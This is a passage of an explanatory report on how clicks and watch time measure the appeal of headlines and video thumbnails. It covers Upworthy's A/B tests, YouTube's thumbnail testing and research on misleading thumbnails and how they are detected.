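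This evidence doesn't show that curiosity is a mistake. People read mystery stories and solve puzzles for pleasure, and *The demand for and avoidance of information* cites research in which people made real sacrifices to learn things of no practical use. A better sign of a mistake is that people choose differently when they choose in advance. *Urges now, interests later* distinguishes the urge to know something from an interest in it, and reports that people favour urges more when they are choosing for the present. They keep putting off material that interests them, such as works of art. This looks like an example of a problem Beshears and colleagues identified, that when people choose between present and future, their behaviour is a poor guide to what is in their interests.

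### How Upworthy tested its headlines

Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, looked for online material that it thought deserved a bigger audience and republished it under new headlines. According to Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, one early success was a video captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family", which drew 17 million views after Upworthy renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got".

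*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of every A/B test that Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. The 32,487 tests compared 150,817 "packages", each with a headline, an image and sometimes a short description. Together the packages received about 538 million impressions and 8.2 million clicks.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) reports that editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and then tested the most promising, usually four or five. When someone opened a page on the site, the software picked one version at random from the current test, displayed it among the other links and recorded whether the person clicked. The site ran only one test at a time. Editors watched the running totals, stopped the test when they were satisfied, and usually published the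 winner.

The archive contains only totals for each package, so it does not record who clicked, how long they read or what the images looked like. Some packages appeared at the bottom of a page, which many visitors never reached, so their click-through rates understate how often people who saw the headline clicked on it.

Matias and colleagues later issued a correction saying that randomisation had probably failed between June 2013 and January 2014, which may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total. They suspect that a cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic, was serving everyone the same package. According to the Upworthy Research Archive website, they and the researchers behind six published studies checked whether the problem affected those studies' results, and no finding changed materially.

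### Negative words and simple words

Robertson and colleagues compared headlines for the same story in 12,448 of these tests. They used a standard dictionary to count positive and negative words. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

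These changes are relative to an average click-through rate of 1.39%, or 139 clicks per 10,000 impressions, so a negative word adds about three clicks and a positive word removes about one. An editor could not have detected this in a single test. A typical package had about 3,600 impressions and so about 50 clicks, and chance alone would often move the number of clicks by seven in either direction. Reliably detecting a 2.3% difference between two headlines would take roughly two million impressions for each, so researchers can find such effects only by pooling thousands of tests.

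Words associated with sadness raised a headline's click-through rate, words associated with fear lowered it, and words associated with anger made no clear difference. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that all three would raise it. They suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share, which others can see, than when they decide what to read.

A story's publication date mattered far more than its emotional words. Publishing a story one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) later was associated with about 27% lower odds of a click, while one standard deviation more negative words raised the odds by only 1.5%. Robertson and colleagues conclude that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new. The site's audience may also have changed.

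The evidence for simple wording is weaker. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, scored headlines on word commonness, readability, informality and length. In 7,371 tests at *The Washington Post*, simpler headlines won more clicks, but the correlation was only 0.055, which means that differences in simplicity accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in clicks. At Upworthy the correlation was 0.022, or about 0.05% of the variation. Shulman and colleagues argue that small effects matter to a site with some 70 million visitors a month. By their estimate, raising a click-through rate from 2.0% to 2.1% would bring simpler stories over 200,000 more readers.

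Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, found no significant effect of readability in 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines. They used a single readability formula and recorded only which headline in each pair was easier to read, not by how much. Choices like these can easily make an effect as small as the one at Upworthy appear or disappear.

Gligorić and colleagues confirmed that negative words help, and found that winning headlines tended to be longer and to contain "I", "he" or "she", while "we" was more common in losing ones. Yet predictions based on all these features together were right only 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even for the pairs they predicted best, where the gap in clicks was large, accuracy reached only 58.3%. Professionals may do no better. Shulman and colleagues showed six pairs of headlines from *The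 Washington Post* to a group of professional writers, many of them current or former journalists, who picked the winner about half the time. This helps explain why publishers test headlines instead of relying on an editor's judgement.

All of these studies are limited in what they can show about kinds of words, because Upworthy assigned headlines to visitors at random but its writers chose the wording. A writer who uses "awful" may also pick a more dramatic detail from the story. A large enough test can show that one headline caused more clicks than another, but attributing the difference to its negative words requires comparing thousands of headlines that also differ in other ways.

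### How much to withhold

Aubin Le Quéré and Matias tested whether the middle version of a headline like the library one does best. They scored each headline by averaging the concreteness ratings of its words, on a scale where "tomato" gets 5 and "idea" gets 1.62. They automatically gave names of people, places and organisations a 5. The scores correlated fairly well (0.61) with people's ratings of whole headlines.

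In 8,977 tests, the effect of concreteness depended on the other headlines in the test. The more concrete headline did better when all the headlines were very vague, with a predicted 91 clicks per 10,000 impressions against 86, but the vaguer one did better when all were very concrete, with 117 against 106. These are the two extremes, so most differences were smaller. Adding detail helped in about 9% of tests, removing it helped in about 51%, and neither made a clear difference in the rest.

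Earlier experiments disagreed about whether curiosity headlines beat plain summaries. Of the nine results Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list, three favoured the summaries, two favoured curiosity, and four showed no clear difference. This could be because headlines work best when they reveal a moderate amount. If so, making a headline vaguer would help or hurt depending on how much it revealed to begin with.

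The result fits Loewenstein's theory, but the link is indirect. The score measures how easily people can picture what the words describe, not how much the headline leaves out. For example, "Norwich librarian opens old book and screams" is concrete but leaves out why the librarian screamed. Nobody measured what readers knew or how curious they felt. Visitors to Upworthy had often arrived by clicking on this kind of headline, so they may like vagueness more than most people do.

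In other studies, clickbait did not attract more clicks or arouse more curiosity. *The curiosity effect* reports that visitors to nine local newspaper websites favoured summary headlines. In a related laboratory experiment, people who saw summary headlines found them more informative and expected a clearer article. In *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?*, Molina, Sundar and colleagues (2021) gave one news story several headlines, each with a single clickbait feature such as a question or a list. The clickbait versions aroused no more curiosity than the ordinary one; a question makes readers curious only if they care about the answer.

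In Penn State's *Clickbait headlines might not lure readers much, may confuse AI*, the same researchers suggest that clickbait is now too common to stand out and that bad publicity has made readers wary. That would fit the decline in Upworthy's click-through rates. Researchers may also be studying different things when they study clickbait. When Molina and colleagues ran four automatic clickbait detectors on the same headlines, the detectors agreed only 47% of the time.

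### What happens after the click

Upworthy's test records don't cover what happens after a click. Munger, Luca and colleagues (2020), in *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning*, examined how reading a story under a clickbait headline affects people. According to a 2019 preprint of the study, participants read the same politically neutral report on American employment figures under one of four headlines. One said plainly that President Trump's economic policies were working, and another that they were not. The other two added an opening that told readers the opposing party would not like the news. A further group read a story about sport.

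Afterwards, participants rated how warmly they felt towards each party and towards online and traditional media, and answered questions about the facts in the report. The researchers ran the experiment on 1,663 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and on Facebook users recruited with a deliberately eye-catching advertisement. In both samples, clickbait had no detectable effect on hostility between the parties, trust in the media or memory of the facts.

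In the abstract of a talk on the study, Munger called the Mechanical Turk sample "essentially useless" because it included nobody with very poor digital skills. The Facebook sample did include such people, but many of them found the survey too difficult. Of the 2,766 people who clicked on the advertisement, only 1,232 finished the survey.

The design also limits how far the null result applies to curiosity headlines. The clickbait versions stated the news and appealed to party loyalty rather than withholding information. The researchers assigned the story, so participants could not regret choosing it. Participants read only one article, which provides little evidence about the effect of seeing such headlines for years. They also rated the media in general, so their ratings would not have shown a loss of trust in the site that published the headline.

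Some experiments have found this narrower kind of harm. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* (Wasike, 2026) reviews research in which headlines that mentioned something without naming it attracted more clicks but made their stories seem less credible. It also cites work in which question headlines reduced readers' understanding of the story. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* describes earlier findings that false impressions from a headline can persist even when the article corrects them. These results are compatible with those of Munger and colleagues, because a reader can think less of one story without losing trust in the media as a whole.

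Wasike also tested whether people can learn to resist clickbait. He asked 858 American social media users to sort ten headlines into clickbait and ordinary news. They got 5.7 right on average, compared with the five expected from guessing. Half of the participants then read a short lesson on clickbait techniques, and the rest read one on how news stories open. The clickbait lesson made people better at recognising clickbait headlines but did not significantly improve their overall score. It also slightly reduced their stated willingness to click, read and share, from 2.99 to 2.85 on a five-point scale, compared with a fall from 2.83 to 2.79 in the other group. The difference was significant for reading and sharing but not for clicking. Participants only reported what they would do, and they may act differently when a headline catches them off guard.

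None of these experiments tracked whether readers later returned to the site. A publisher has much more reason to write headlines that match its articles if disappointed readers stay away than if they forget which site disappointed them.

### What the clicks leave open

Robertson and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how readers felt, and one of the tests they reproduce shows why clicks cannot answer that question. Upworthy tried two headlines for the same story, which appears to be about rape in the armed forces. In one, it asked readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss, and that headline got 92 clicks per 10,000 impressions. In the other, it asked people who support the troops to spare 12 minutes, and that one got 21. The share of visitors who would have wanted to see the story, had they known exactly what was in it, can match at most one of those click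 rates.

The 71 extra clicks might have come from people who were glad to find a story they would have missed under the duller headline, or equally from people who clicked in shock and regretted it. A publisher could find out by asking a random sample of readers under each headline whether the story was worth their time. If the stronger headline brings in more readers and they are just as satisfied, it has helped people find something they wanted, but if satisfaction drops sharply, many of the extra clicks were mistakes.

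The findings only partly apply to video. Some of Upworthy's articles led to videos, and the 12 minutes in that headline were presumably a running time. But a video's title appears beside a thumbnail, whose effect needs separate testing, and the archive does not include Upworthy's images. Upworthy also showed each headline to randomly chosen visitors, whereas a ranking model selects the people it predicts are most likely to click. A phrase that puts off the average reader may still succeed if the model shows it mainly to people who like such phrases.

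Upworthy's tests also counted every click equally, whatever the reader did next, so they cannot show which titles would do best on a feed that ranks by expected watch time.

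## Video thumbnails: how they are tested, chosen and made to mislead

Creators on YouTube can run the kind of test that Upworthy ran, but YouTube picks the winner by minutes watched instead of clicks. YouTube announced the tool in 2023 and began releasing it in 2024 (Tubefilter, 2025). Creators have since run more than 40 million tests of titles and thumbnails, according to a YouTube post quoted in *Next Year, YouTube Will Allow Testing Different Versions of the Same Video* (Heer, 2026). That is over a thousand times as many tests as Upworthy's archive contains.

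### Running a test

YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* explains how creators test titles and thumbnails. In YouTube Studio, the software for managing a channel, a creator can add up to three titles, thumbnails or combinations of the two to a video. YouTube splits viewers into roughly equal groups and shows each group a different version over the same period. Each account always sees the same version, which YouTube (2024) says stops people from clicking on the same video twice by mistake. YouTube may also show a small control group only the default version, and this group does not count towards the result.

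The test runs until one version has a significantly larger watch time share (its portion of the test's total watch time) or until two weeks have passed. If there is a winner, YouTube then shows it to everyone. Many tests end without one, in which case everyone sees the version the creator uploaded first. The creator can override either outcome. An earlier form of the tool, described in YouTube's *Test & compare thumbnails*, also labelled a thumbnail "preferred" if it had probably done better but the evidence was too weak to declare it the winner.

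YouTube chose watch time because it reflects both whether people click and how long they stay. It argued that picking winners by click-through rate could encourage clickbait, which drives viewers away after they click. YouTube also says a good thumbnail helps people avoid wasting time on the wrong videos. The company had applied similar reasoning to its recommendations in 2012. Many tools from other companies still pick winners by clicks. They often show the versions one after another, so a thumbnail shown on Saturday may beat one shown on Monday only because more people had free time.

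### What a watch-time test rewards

Suppose a creator has made a twenty-minute video about restoring an old safe. At the end he opens it and finds a bundle of gas bills. He tests three thumbnails for this video:

- *Honest:* the safe, half restored.
- *Crude bait:* a famous footballer standing next to the safe. He does not appear in the video.
- *Bait with a delayed payoff:* the safe door slightly open, with golden light coming from inside.

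People who came for the footballer soon realise that he is missing. People who want to know what is in the safe have to keep watching, because the golden light opens a curiosity gap that the video closes only at the end. With invented but plausible numbers, 1,000 impressions of each thumbnail might produce these results:

| Thumbnail | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Watch time share |
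|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-restored safe | 40 | 6 | 240 | 26% |
| Footballer | 100 | 2 | 200 | 21% |
| Golden light | 100 | 5 | 500 | 53% |

Under YouTube's rule, the thumbnail with the golden light wins easily and the one with the footballer comes last. If the test counted only clicks, the two misleading thumbnails would tie and the honest one would come last. Both misleading thumbnails get 2.5 times as many clicks as the honest one, so either would beat it under YouTube's rule if the people who clicked stayed for more than 2.4 minutes on average.

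The totals also don't show who watched. Suppose the 40 people who would have clicked on the honest picture also click on the golden light and watch for their usual six minutes. The other 60 must then have watched for 260 minutes in total, a little over four minutes each. Even if all 60 feel cheated, those minutes count in the thumbnail's favour. Nobody can watch for less than zero minutes, so attracting the wrong people never lowers a thumbnail's total. The footballer thumbnail must have lost because some people who enjoy restoration videos didn't recognise this as one, or left sooner than they otherwise would have.

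YouTube's argument therefore works for thumbnails that put off or confuse people who would have liked the video, but less well for thumbnails that attract those people along with others who will be disappointed.

The test also identifies profitable bait much faster than it rules out unprofitable bait. The estimates below are for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level, assuming that viewing times among people who click have a standard deviation equal to their average. Comparing the golden light with the honest picture takes only about 900 impressions of each. Comparing the footballer with the honest picture takes about 18,000 of each, because their totals are much closer. A small channel could easily learn that the golden light works without ever learning that the footballer does worse than the honest picture. If two thumbnails like the honest one differed by 10%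 in watch time, the test would need about 77,000 impressions of each. This is why YouTube advises creators to start with thumbnails that look very different from each other.

The result can also depend on when the test runs. Early impressions go mostly to people who already know the channel, but the share going to newcomers grows over time. Regular viewers may recognise the half-restored safe as part of a series, while newcomers see only a rusty box. YouTube suggests testing a video as soon as it appears and again after at least 72 hours, to see how a more casual audience reacts.

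### Faces, expressions and lettering

YouTube's *Thumbnail & title tips* suggests that thumbnails aimed at subscribers might show something familiar, such as the creator's best friend, and that those aimed at casual viewers might show a widely relatable emotion, "like a shocked face". It also recommends readable lettering and designs that are not too complex. It states that 90% of the best-performing videos have custom thumbnails, which the creator makes instead of accepting a frame from the video. On its own this is weak evidence that custom thumbnails help, because creators who take trouble over the picture probably take trouble over the video as well, and the figure means little without the corresponding percentage for videos that did badly.

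A controlled study of shocked faces would change the expression and keep the person, background, lettering and video the same. It would need many videos, since one creator's shocked face may be more appealing than another's. Most thumbnail tests do not isolate one change. A creator who replaces a landscape with a screaming face and red capitals can find out which thumbnail got more watch time, but not whether the face or the capitals caused the difference. If researchers could pool YouTube's 40 million tests, as they pooled Upworthy's, they could estimate the effect of a face or an expression much more precisely than any creator can.

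Design details can affect how often people click on a video without giving them any information about it. In an old post about how it designs its site, YouTube described removing a thin border from around thumbnails, which increased clicks on suggested videos by nearly 2%. YouTube made the change for everyone. According to the post, the company's standard of success at the time was that people subscribe to more channels and "spend more time watching them".

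MrBeast, a creator with more than 400 million subscribers, built thumbnail tests into ViewStats, his analytics service. Tubefilter reports that when he changes the style of his thumbnails in response to new findings, many other creators quickly do the same. But a style that worked for his videos and audience may not work for theirs.

Popular thumbnail styles can also become less effective as more creators use them. YouTube warns creators that orange may stand out until everyone uses it, and then purple might stand out instead. Robertson and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the decline in clicks at Upworthy. An experiment that found an advantage for shocked faces in 2024 might therefore produce a different result today, especially if many creators had acted on the finding.

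### Thumbnails made by software

In July 2026, YouTube added thumbnail generation to Ask Studio, the chat assistant in YouTube Studio. Creators can ask it for a thumbnail for a new video, then adjust the colours and layout by chatting. YouTube said the pictures would suit the video's themes and the creator's style. Moon (2026) reported the launch on 25 July in *YouTube adds new tools to make creating thumbnails easier*.

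The same update allowed creators to upload custom thumbnails for Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, but at first only if they belonged to the Partner Program, through which creators earn money from their videos. Creators could not run A/B tests on these thumbnails at the July launch, PPC Land noted. By 24 November, everyone could upload them, according to *YouTube enables custom Shorts thumbnails* (Hutchinson, 2026).

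There is little evidence yet on how well generated thumbnails perform. Uppbeat's *YouTube Studio Adds Custom Shorts Thumbnails and AI Thumbnail Generation* describes Away Days, a channel that had tested two or three human-made thumbnails on every upload for seven years. When its creator, Ellis Platten, added YouTube's generated thumbnail to these tests, it began to win more often than it lost. He said one video went from 100,000 views to 500,000. The test results are better evidence than the rise in views, because views can rise for reasons unrelated to the thumbnail. But this is one channel's account of its own tests, and it omits the number of tests.

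If generated pictures perform well, part of the reason may be quantity. A creator who used to draw two thumbnails can now generate twenty and test the most striking three. Having more candidates makes it more likely that one will hold attention for a reason that has little to do with the video. Software can also produce a convincing picture of something that never happened, such as someone finding a safe full of gold. The creator has to notice and reject it, even though it may be the picture most likely to win the test.

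### Different thumbnails for different viewers

An ordinary test picks one winning thumbnail for all viewers. On 23 September 2026, at its annual event for creators, YouTube announced "dynamic thumbnails", which can use several for the same video. Spider's Web's *Ten sam film na YouTubie, trzy różne wersje* (2026) reported that the feature would automatically match the thumbnail to individual viewers' preferences.

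Most of the tools from the event still had no release date in mid-October, according to *Neal Mohan bets YouTube's future on brand deals and 35-country affiliates* (Rijo, 2026). Dynamic thumbnails were available by December, according to *Klick-Roulette* (Schock, 2026), which cites a YouTube post of 7 December. The post gave no figures for the thumbnails' effect on clicks or viewing.

YouTube first assigns the thumbnails to viewers at random, as in an ordinary test. It then gradually shows the more successful ones to more people, and different audiences can end up with different winners. Statisticians call this general approach a bandit method, after a gambler who tries several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and increasingly plays the one that pays best. It shows badly performing thumbnails to fewer people than a test that keeps the groups equal for two weeks.

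Whether viewers benefit depends on how the pictures differ. If a video covers both growing and cooking tomatoes, YouTube could show the plants to gardeners and the soup to cooks, and each group would get an accurate picture of the part that interests it. The safe video is less reassuring. Suppose that 1,000 impressions are divided equally between regular viewers and strangers, and that the two thumbnails would earn these totals:

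| Thumbnail | Minutes from 500 regular viewers | Minutes from 500 strangers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-restored safe | 400 | 40 | 440 |
| Golden light | 280 | 135 | 415 |

An ordinary test would choose the honest picture for everyone. If dynamic thumbnails also went by watch time, they would show the honest picture to regular viewers and the golden light to strangers, for a total of 535 minutes watched. The regular viewers' watch time would no longer keep the misleading picture from strangers, who know least about the channel.

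YouTube also plans to let creators test up to three cuts of the same video to see which "hook", or opening, works best. Heer reports that this will launch in 2027 and that AI will check whether the cuts are similar enough. Depending on how much variation YouTube allows, the maker of the safe video might also test how strongly the first minute should hint at treasure. Rijo reports that some creators interviewed after the announcement worried that testing would make all videos feel alike.

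### What researchers count as misleading

The safe is an invented example, but researchers have collected real thumbnails that misrepresent their videos. For *ThumbnailTruth*, Naveed, Uzmi and Qazi (2025) assembled 2,843 videos from searches in Brazil, Indonesia, Italy, Mexico, Pakistan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Naveed, Pervez and colleagues (2026) analysed the same videos further in *Separating Clicks from Baits*, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

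The researchers simulated a location in each country, searched for popular terms and followed YouTube's recommendations. They also searched for single characters, after noticing that searching for "f" or a full stop brought up many misleading thumbnails. They aimed for 200 misleading and 200 accurate thumbnails per country. Two people, one of them an author who had helped choose the videos, then compared each thumbnail with its video to judge whether it was misleading. They watched videos under five minutes in full and sampled the beginning, middle and end of longer ones.

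Their written rules defined a thumbnail as misleading if it exaggerated, made a false promise or did not match the video's theme. A thumbnail that exaggerated slightly but represented the theme correctly counted as accurate. The two judges agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The researchers dropped the videos the judges disagreed on, along with some that had become unavailable or that the software could not process, leaving 1,359 misleading and 1,484 accurate thumbnails.

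Agreement was probably this close partly because the researchers were looking for misleading thumbnails, so they are likely to have picked clear cases. Someone judging every thumbnail on an ordinary homepage would find more borderline cases.

Naveed and colleagues describe six tactics or trends among the misleading thumbnails:

- exaggerated transformations, such as before-and-after pictures of rapid weight loss;
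- celebrities in compromising places, such as jail or hospital, often with invented speech bubbles;
- fantasies of wealth, with mansions, cars and private planes;
- fabricated images, such as a cross between a person and an animal, or false claims such as "divorce confirmed";
- provocative language, including swear words and "exclusive";
- regional trends, such as the disturbing thumbnails that people find by searching for a full stop.

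Misleading thumbnails in Pakistan and Spain mostly featured athletes, while American ones tended to feature YouTubers and film actors. Implausible scenes were more common in the four developing countries, and hints of celebrity drama were more common in the four developed ones. Deceptive titles were rare in every country, so these creators seem to have misled viewers mainly through images.

The study cannot show how common misleading thumbnails are, because the researchers deliberately made them about half of the sample. Misleading thumbnails can reach large audiences. The 1,359 videos had a total of more than 7.6 billion views, an average of about 5.6 million, and each of the ten most popular had over 100 million. But many viewers may have recognised the thumbnail as a joke or enjoyed the video anyway, so view counts don't measure how many people felt deceived. Measuring how common the problem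 is would require a random sample of the thumbnails that people actually see, with popular ones counted more often.

### How well software detects them

Earlier clickbait classifiers often ignored the thumbnail. For example, Gothankar, Di Troia and Stamp trained theirs on the text, channel statistics and viewer reactions of 8,219 videos (*Clickbait Detection in YouTube Videos*, 2021).

Naveed and colleagues gave language models the thumbnail, the subtitles and a written description of the video, and asked whether the thumbnail was misleading. In the most elaborate version, the software also supplied two worked examples involving similar videos, one misleading and one accurate. These were the best results for each model:

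| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 67.3% |

Five people each judged 50 videos from the same limited materials, without watching the videos. They were right 71.6% of the time, measured against the verdicts of two judges who had watched them. Current models are far more capable than the ones in the table, so a platform could probably achieve much higher scores now.

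The worked examples helped most where a model lacked knowledge of local culture. Without them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was above 93% in some countries but only about 80% in Italy, Brazil and Pakistan. It exceeded 90% in every country once the examples were included. GPT-4o failed to recognise the footballer Lionel Messi in a fabricated picture, and all the models did poorly on thumbnails that advertised a full film when the video contained only a slideshow.

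It is less clear whether the models were comparing the thumbnail with the video. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw only the thumbnail, without worked examples, it was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 89.2% when it also had the subtitles and description. These figures exclude cases it refused to judge. It must have relied heavily on what misleading thumbnails tend to look like. That works when a thumbnail shows a cross between a person and an animal, which is unlikely to appear in any video. But a detector that judges by appearance may flag a lurid thumbnail that is accurate and miss a dull one that is misleading.

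Claude 3.5 Sonnet also performed much worse on 197 videos that an earlier team had collected. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.72 out of 1. The earlier team's specialised classifier scored almost exactly the same. Claude's lower score could be due to the videos or to how the earlier team labelled them, but either way the 93.8% is not a reliable guide to how a detector would perform across YouTube.

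Even that accuracy would cause problems on YouTube itself. At its best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught about 94% of misleading thumbnails and wrongly flagged about 7% of accurate ones. Suppose that 5% of all thumbnails are misleading. Out of 1,000, the software would correctly flag 47 and wrongly flag about 66, so most of the flagged thumbnails would be accurate. With 20 million uploads a day, it would wrongly flag about 1.3 million daily. Naveed and colleagues propose that people review flagged thumbnails before YouTube acts on them. They estimate that checking every upload with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about $25 million a month, only 0.5% of YouTube's revenue, before paying any reviewers.

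### YouTube's rules and their enforcement

YouTube's policy, as quoted by Naveed and colleagues, prohibits thumbnails that "mislead viewers to think they're about to view something that's not in ...". YouTube can remove the thumbnail and, in severe cases, close the channel. To find violations, it relies on user reports and its own detection software. Creators who break its rules with thumbnails they are testing may also lose access to the testing tool.

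In December 2024, YouTube announced stricter enforcement in India against "egregious clickbait", meaning videos whose title or thumbnail promises something the video does not deliver, especially about breaking news or current events. For example, a title might say that the president has resigned when the video never mentions a resignation. YouTube said it would focus on new uploads and would at first remove these videos without giving the channel a strike, the formal penalty that can lead to its closure. A creator whose video had already earned most of its views would therefore have lost little when it was removed.

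The evidence on enforcement is thin. Naveed and colleagues report that only 65 videos disappeared from their collection in seven weeks. Even if all 65 had misleading thumbnails, that would be just under 5% of the misleading videos. The misleading videos had been on the site for an average of 442 days, and the ten most popular for an average of 924.

These figures could make enforcement look either better or worse than it is. Some of the 65 videos may have disappeared because their makers deleted them or because of a copyright complaint. But the researchers could collect only videos that were still on the site. If YouTube removes most misleading videos within hours, the misleading videos in the sample would be the ones it had missed. A better study would record new uploads as they appear and follow them over time. It would also have to include India, which was not one of the eight countries,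 to show whether the 2024 announcement made a difference.

Stricter enforcement would still deal only with deception. Under the rules the two judges followed, the footballer next to the safe is clearly misleading. The golden light is harder to classify because the video is about a safe and the safe does open. A judge might well call the light a minor exaggeration and pass the thumbnail that wins the watch-time test.

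Detectors that compare a thumbnail with its video also miss thumbnails that are accurate but tempting. If the thumbnail and video both show two celebrities shouting at each other, even a detector that made no mistakes would pass the thumbnail, though most viewers might later regret watching.

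## Company records: what happened when platforms changed what they count

YouTube judges thumbnail tests by watch time because in 2012 it stopped ranking videos mainly by clicks. Facebook has since changed what it counts as well. Companies have published some of the results, and leaks and lawsuits have revealed others. These records bear directly on whether engagement matches what viewers want, because a platform that changes its ranking can see whether viewing, survey answers and return visits rise and fall together.

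### YouTube's move from clicks to minutes

In 2011, YouTube launched a machine learning system to maximise views, and views rose sharply. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who later wrote YouTube's public account of its recommendations, told Businessworld journalist Tandon that when staff looked at individual sessions, some of those with the most views seemed to be the worst for the viewer. One person looking for a boxing match clicked on four videos before reaching the fight, because the thumbnails suggested footage of it but the videos showed people talking about it. Each wrong video counted as a view, so recommending more of them raised the view count, which the system was designed to maximise.

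In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, a March 2012 post for creators, YouTube compared its old way of recommending videos to suggesting a television programme because many people had briefly flipped to it. YouTube said that from the following week it would give the most weight to time watched, though it would still consider clicks.

YouTube's views fell by almost 20% in a day. Watch time rose, and Goodrow called the increase the second largest YouTube had seen. Most of the videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear. If views fell by a fifth while total watch time rose, the average view must have become more than 25% longer.

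Views could fall by 20% even if deception affected only a small share of sessions. For example, fifteen sessions might contain one view each, while a sixteenth goes like the boxing fan's, with four wrong videos and then the right one. Removing the wrong videos would reduce the total from 20 views to 16.

Later that year, YouTube wrote that longer viewing "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". It also gave commercial reasons in the same post. People watched 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household watched several hours of television a day, so YouTube had a lot of room to grow. The company was now ranking videos by how much they lengthened a viewer's session on the site, including whatever the viewer watched next. But longer sessions need not mean happier viewers, as Kleinberg and colleagues showed with their model.

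Neither 2012 post includes a measure of satisfaction. Goodrow's account is fairly good evidence that counting minutes watched reduces deception, although he didn't say how many misleading videos disappeared. His account doesn't show whether people watched for longer than they wanted to.

YouTube has recently moved its public view count in the opposite direction. Since 24 August 2026, it has counted a view from the first frame, even if a Short merely appears in someone's feed (YouTube, 2026). The older measure, which requires a click or viewing beyond the first few seconds, is now called "engaged views" and still determines what creators can earn.

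### Training on watches, then on ratings

By 2016, YouTube had like buttons and surveys, but Covington and colleagues instead trained the model that selects candidate videos on watches, counting a completed video as a positive example. They did this because the system recorded vastly more watches than ratings, and hardly anyone had rated the more obscure videos.

The engineers also trained the model on a fixed number of examples from each user, so that a small group of very heavy viewers would not dominate the training. This improved results in live tests.

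Covington and colleagues called this kind of prediction a "surrogate problem", because engineers train the model to predict what people will watch and hope that its predictions will make good recommendations. Their example was a person who has just searched for Taylor Swift. The most likely next video is one from the search results, so a model given the search will predict one of those. But a homepage that repeated people's last search results performed very badly. The engineers improved the recommendations by withholding the order of people's searches from the model. So even a company that cares only about engagement can make its feed worse by predicting behaviour more accurately.

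Three years later, *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) described a YouTube ranking model that predicted both engagement, such as clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. The model made each prediction for every candidate video and combined them by "weighted multiplication". Engineers tuned the weights by hand to do well on both engagement and satisfaction, but did not publish them.

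The weight given to satisfaction can decide which video ranks higher. Suppose a video's score is its expected watch time in minutes multiplied by its predicted star rating, with the rating raised to a power that sets its weight. One video is expected to get 6 minutes and 3 stars, and another 4 minutes and 4 stars. With a power of 1, the first video scores higher, 18 to 16. With a power of 2, the second scores higher, 64 to 54. A company could truthfully describe either formula as balancing satisfaction with engagement.

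In live tests, the best version of the new model raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and the survey measure of satisfaction by 3.07%, compared with a smaller model of the older design. Some of this gain came from size alone, since enlarging the older design by the same amount raised the two measures by 0.1% and 1.89%. The results show that better predictions can improve engagement and satisfaction at once, but the experiment only compared neural network designs, so it didn't test what happens when the two goals conflict. Testing that would require changing the weights given to engagement and satisfaction, then reporting how many minutes of viewing the platform lost for each gain in ratings.

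Zhao and colleagues also corrected for people's tendency to click whatever is near the top of a list, even if something further down would suit them better. A model that learns from those clicks will put the same videos at the top again. The engineers added a small network to estimate how much of each click was due to position, and left that estimate out when they ranked new videos. This raised engagement by 0.24%.

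### Valued watch time

Goodrow concedes in YouTube's account that "not all watchtime is equal", so the company measures valued watch time, which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars. After a video, YouTube asks some viewers to rate it from one to five stars, and it asks those who give a high or low rating why. If someone watches for an hour and gives five stars to 20 minutes of it and three stars to the rest, YouTube counts 60 minutes of watch time and 20 minutes of valued watch time.

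Most people never answer YouTube's surveys, so the company trained a model to predict how each viewer would have rated each video. YouTube checks the predictions against real answers that it kept out of the training data. This check measures the model's accuracy only for people who respond to surveys, and those who always dismiss them may well have different tastes.

YouTube has not said how accurate its predictions are. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that one unnamed platform found a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. Predictions this weak are little help in guessing one person's view of one video, but they can still improve a feed overall because errors partly cancel out over millions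 of recommendations. The review grew out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. It is the best public summary of what these companies have learned, though much of it rests on what participants were willing to say.

Several of them said that it is hard to get answers other than four and five on five-point scales. If so, a rule that counts four and five stars as valuable may include a lot of mediocre viewing. YouTube seems to have been aware of this, because one of its 2018 surveys offered "not good" and then four kinds of praise, ending with "absolutely outstanding". *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation (2026)* assumes that questionnaires directly reflect people's true satisfaction, which is hard to accept when the satisfaction they measure depends on how the options are worded.

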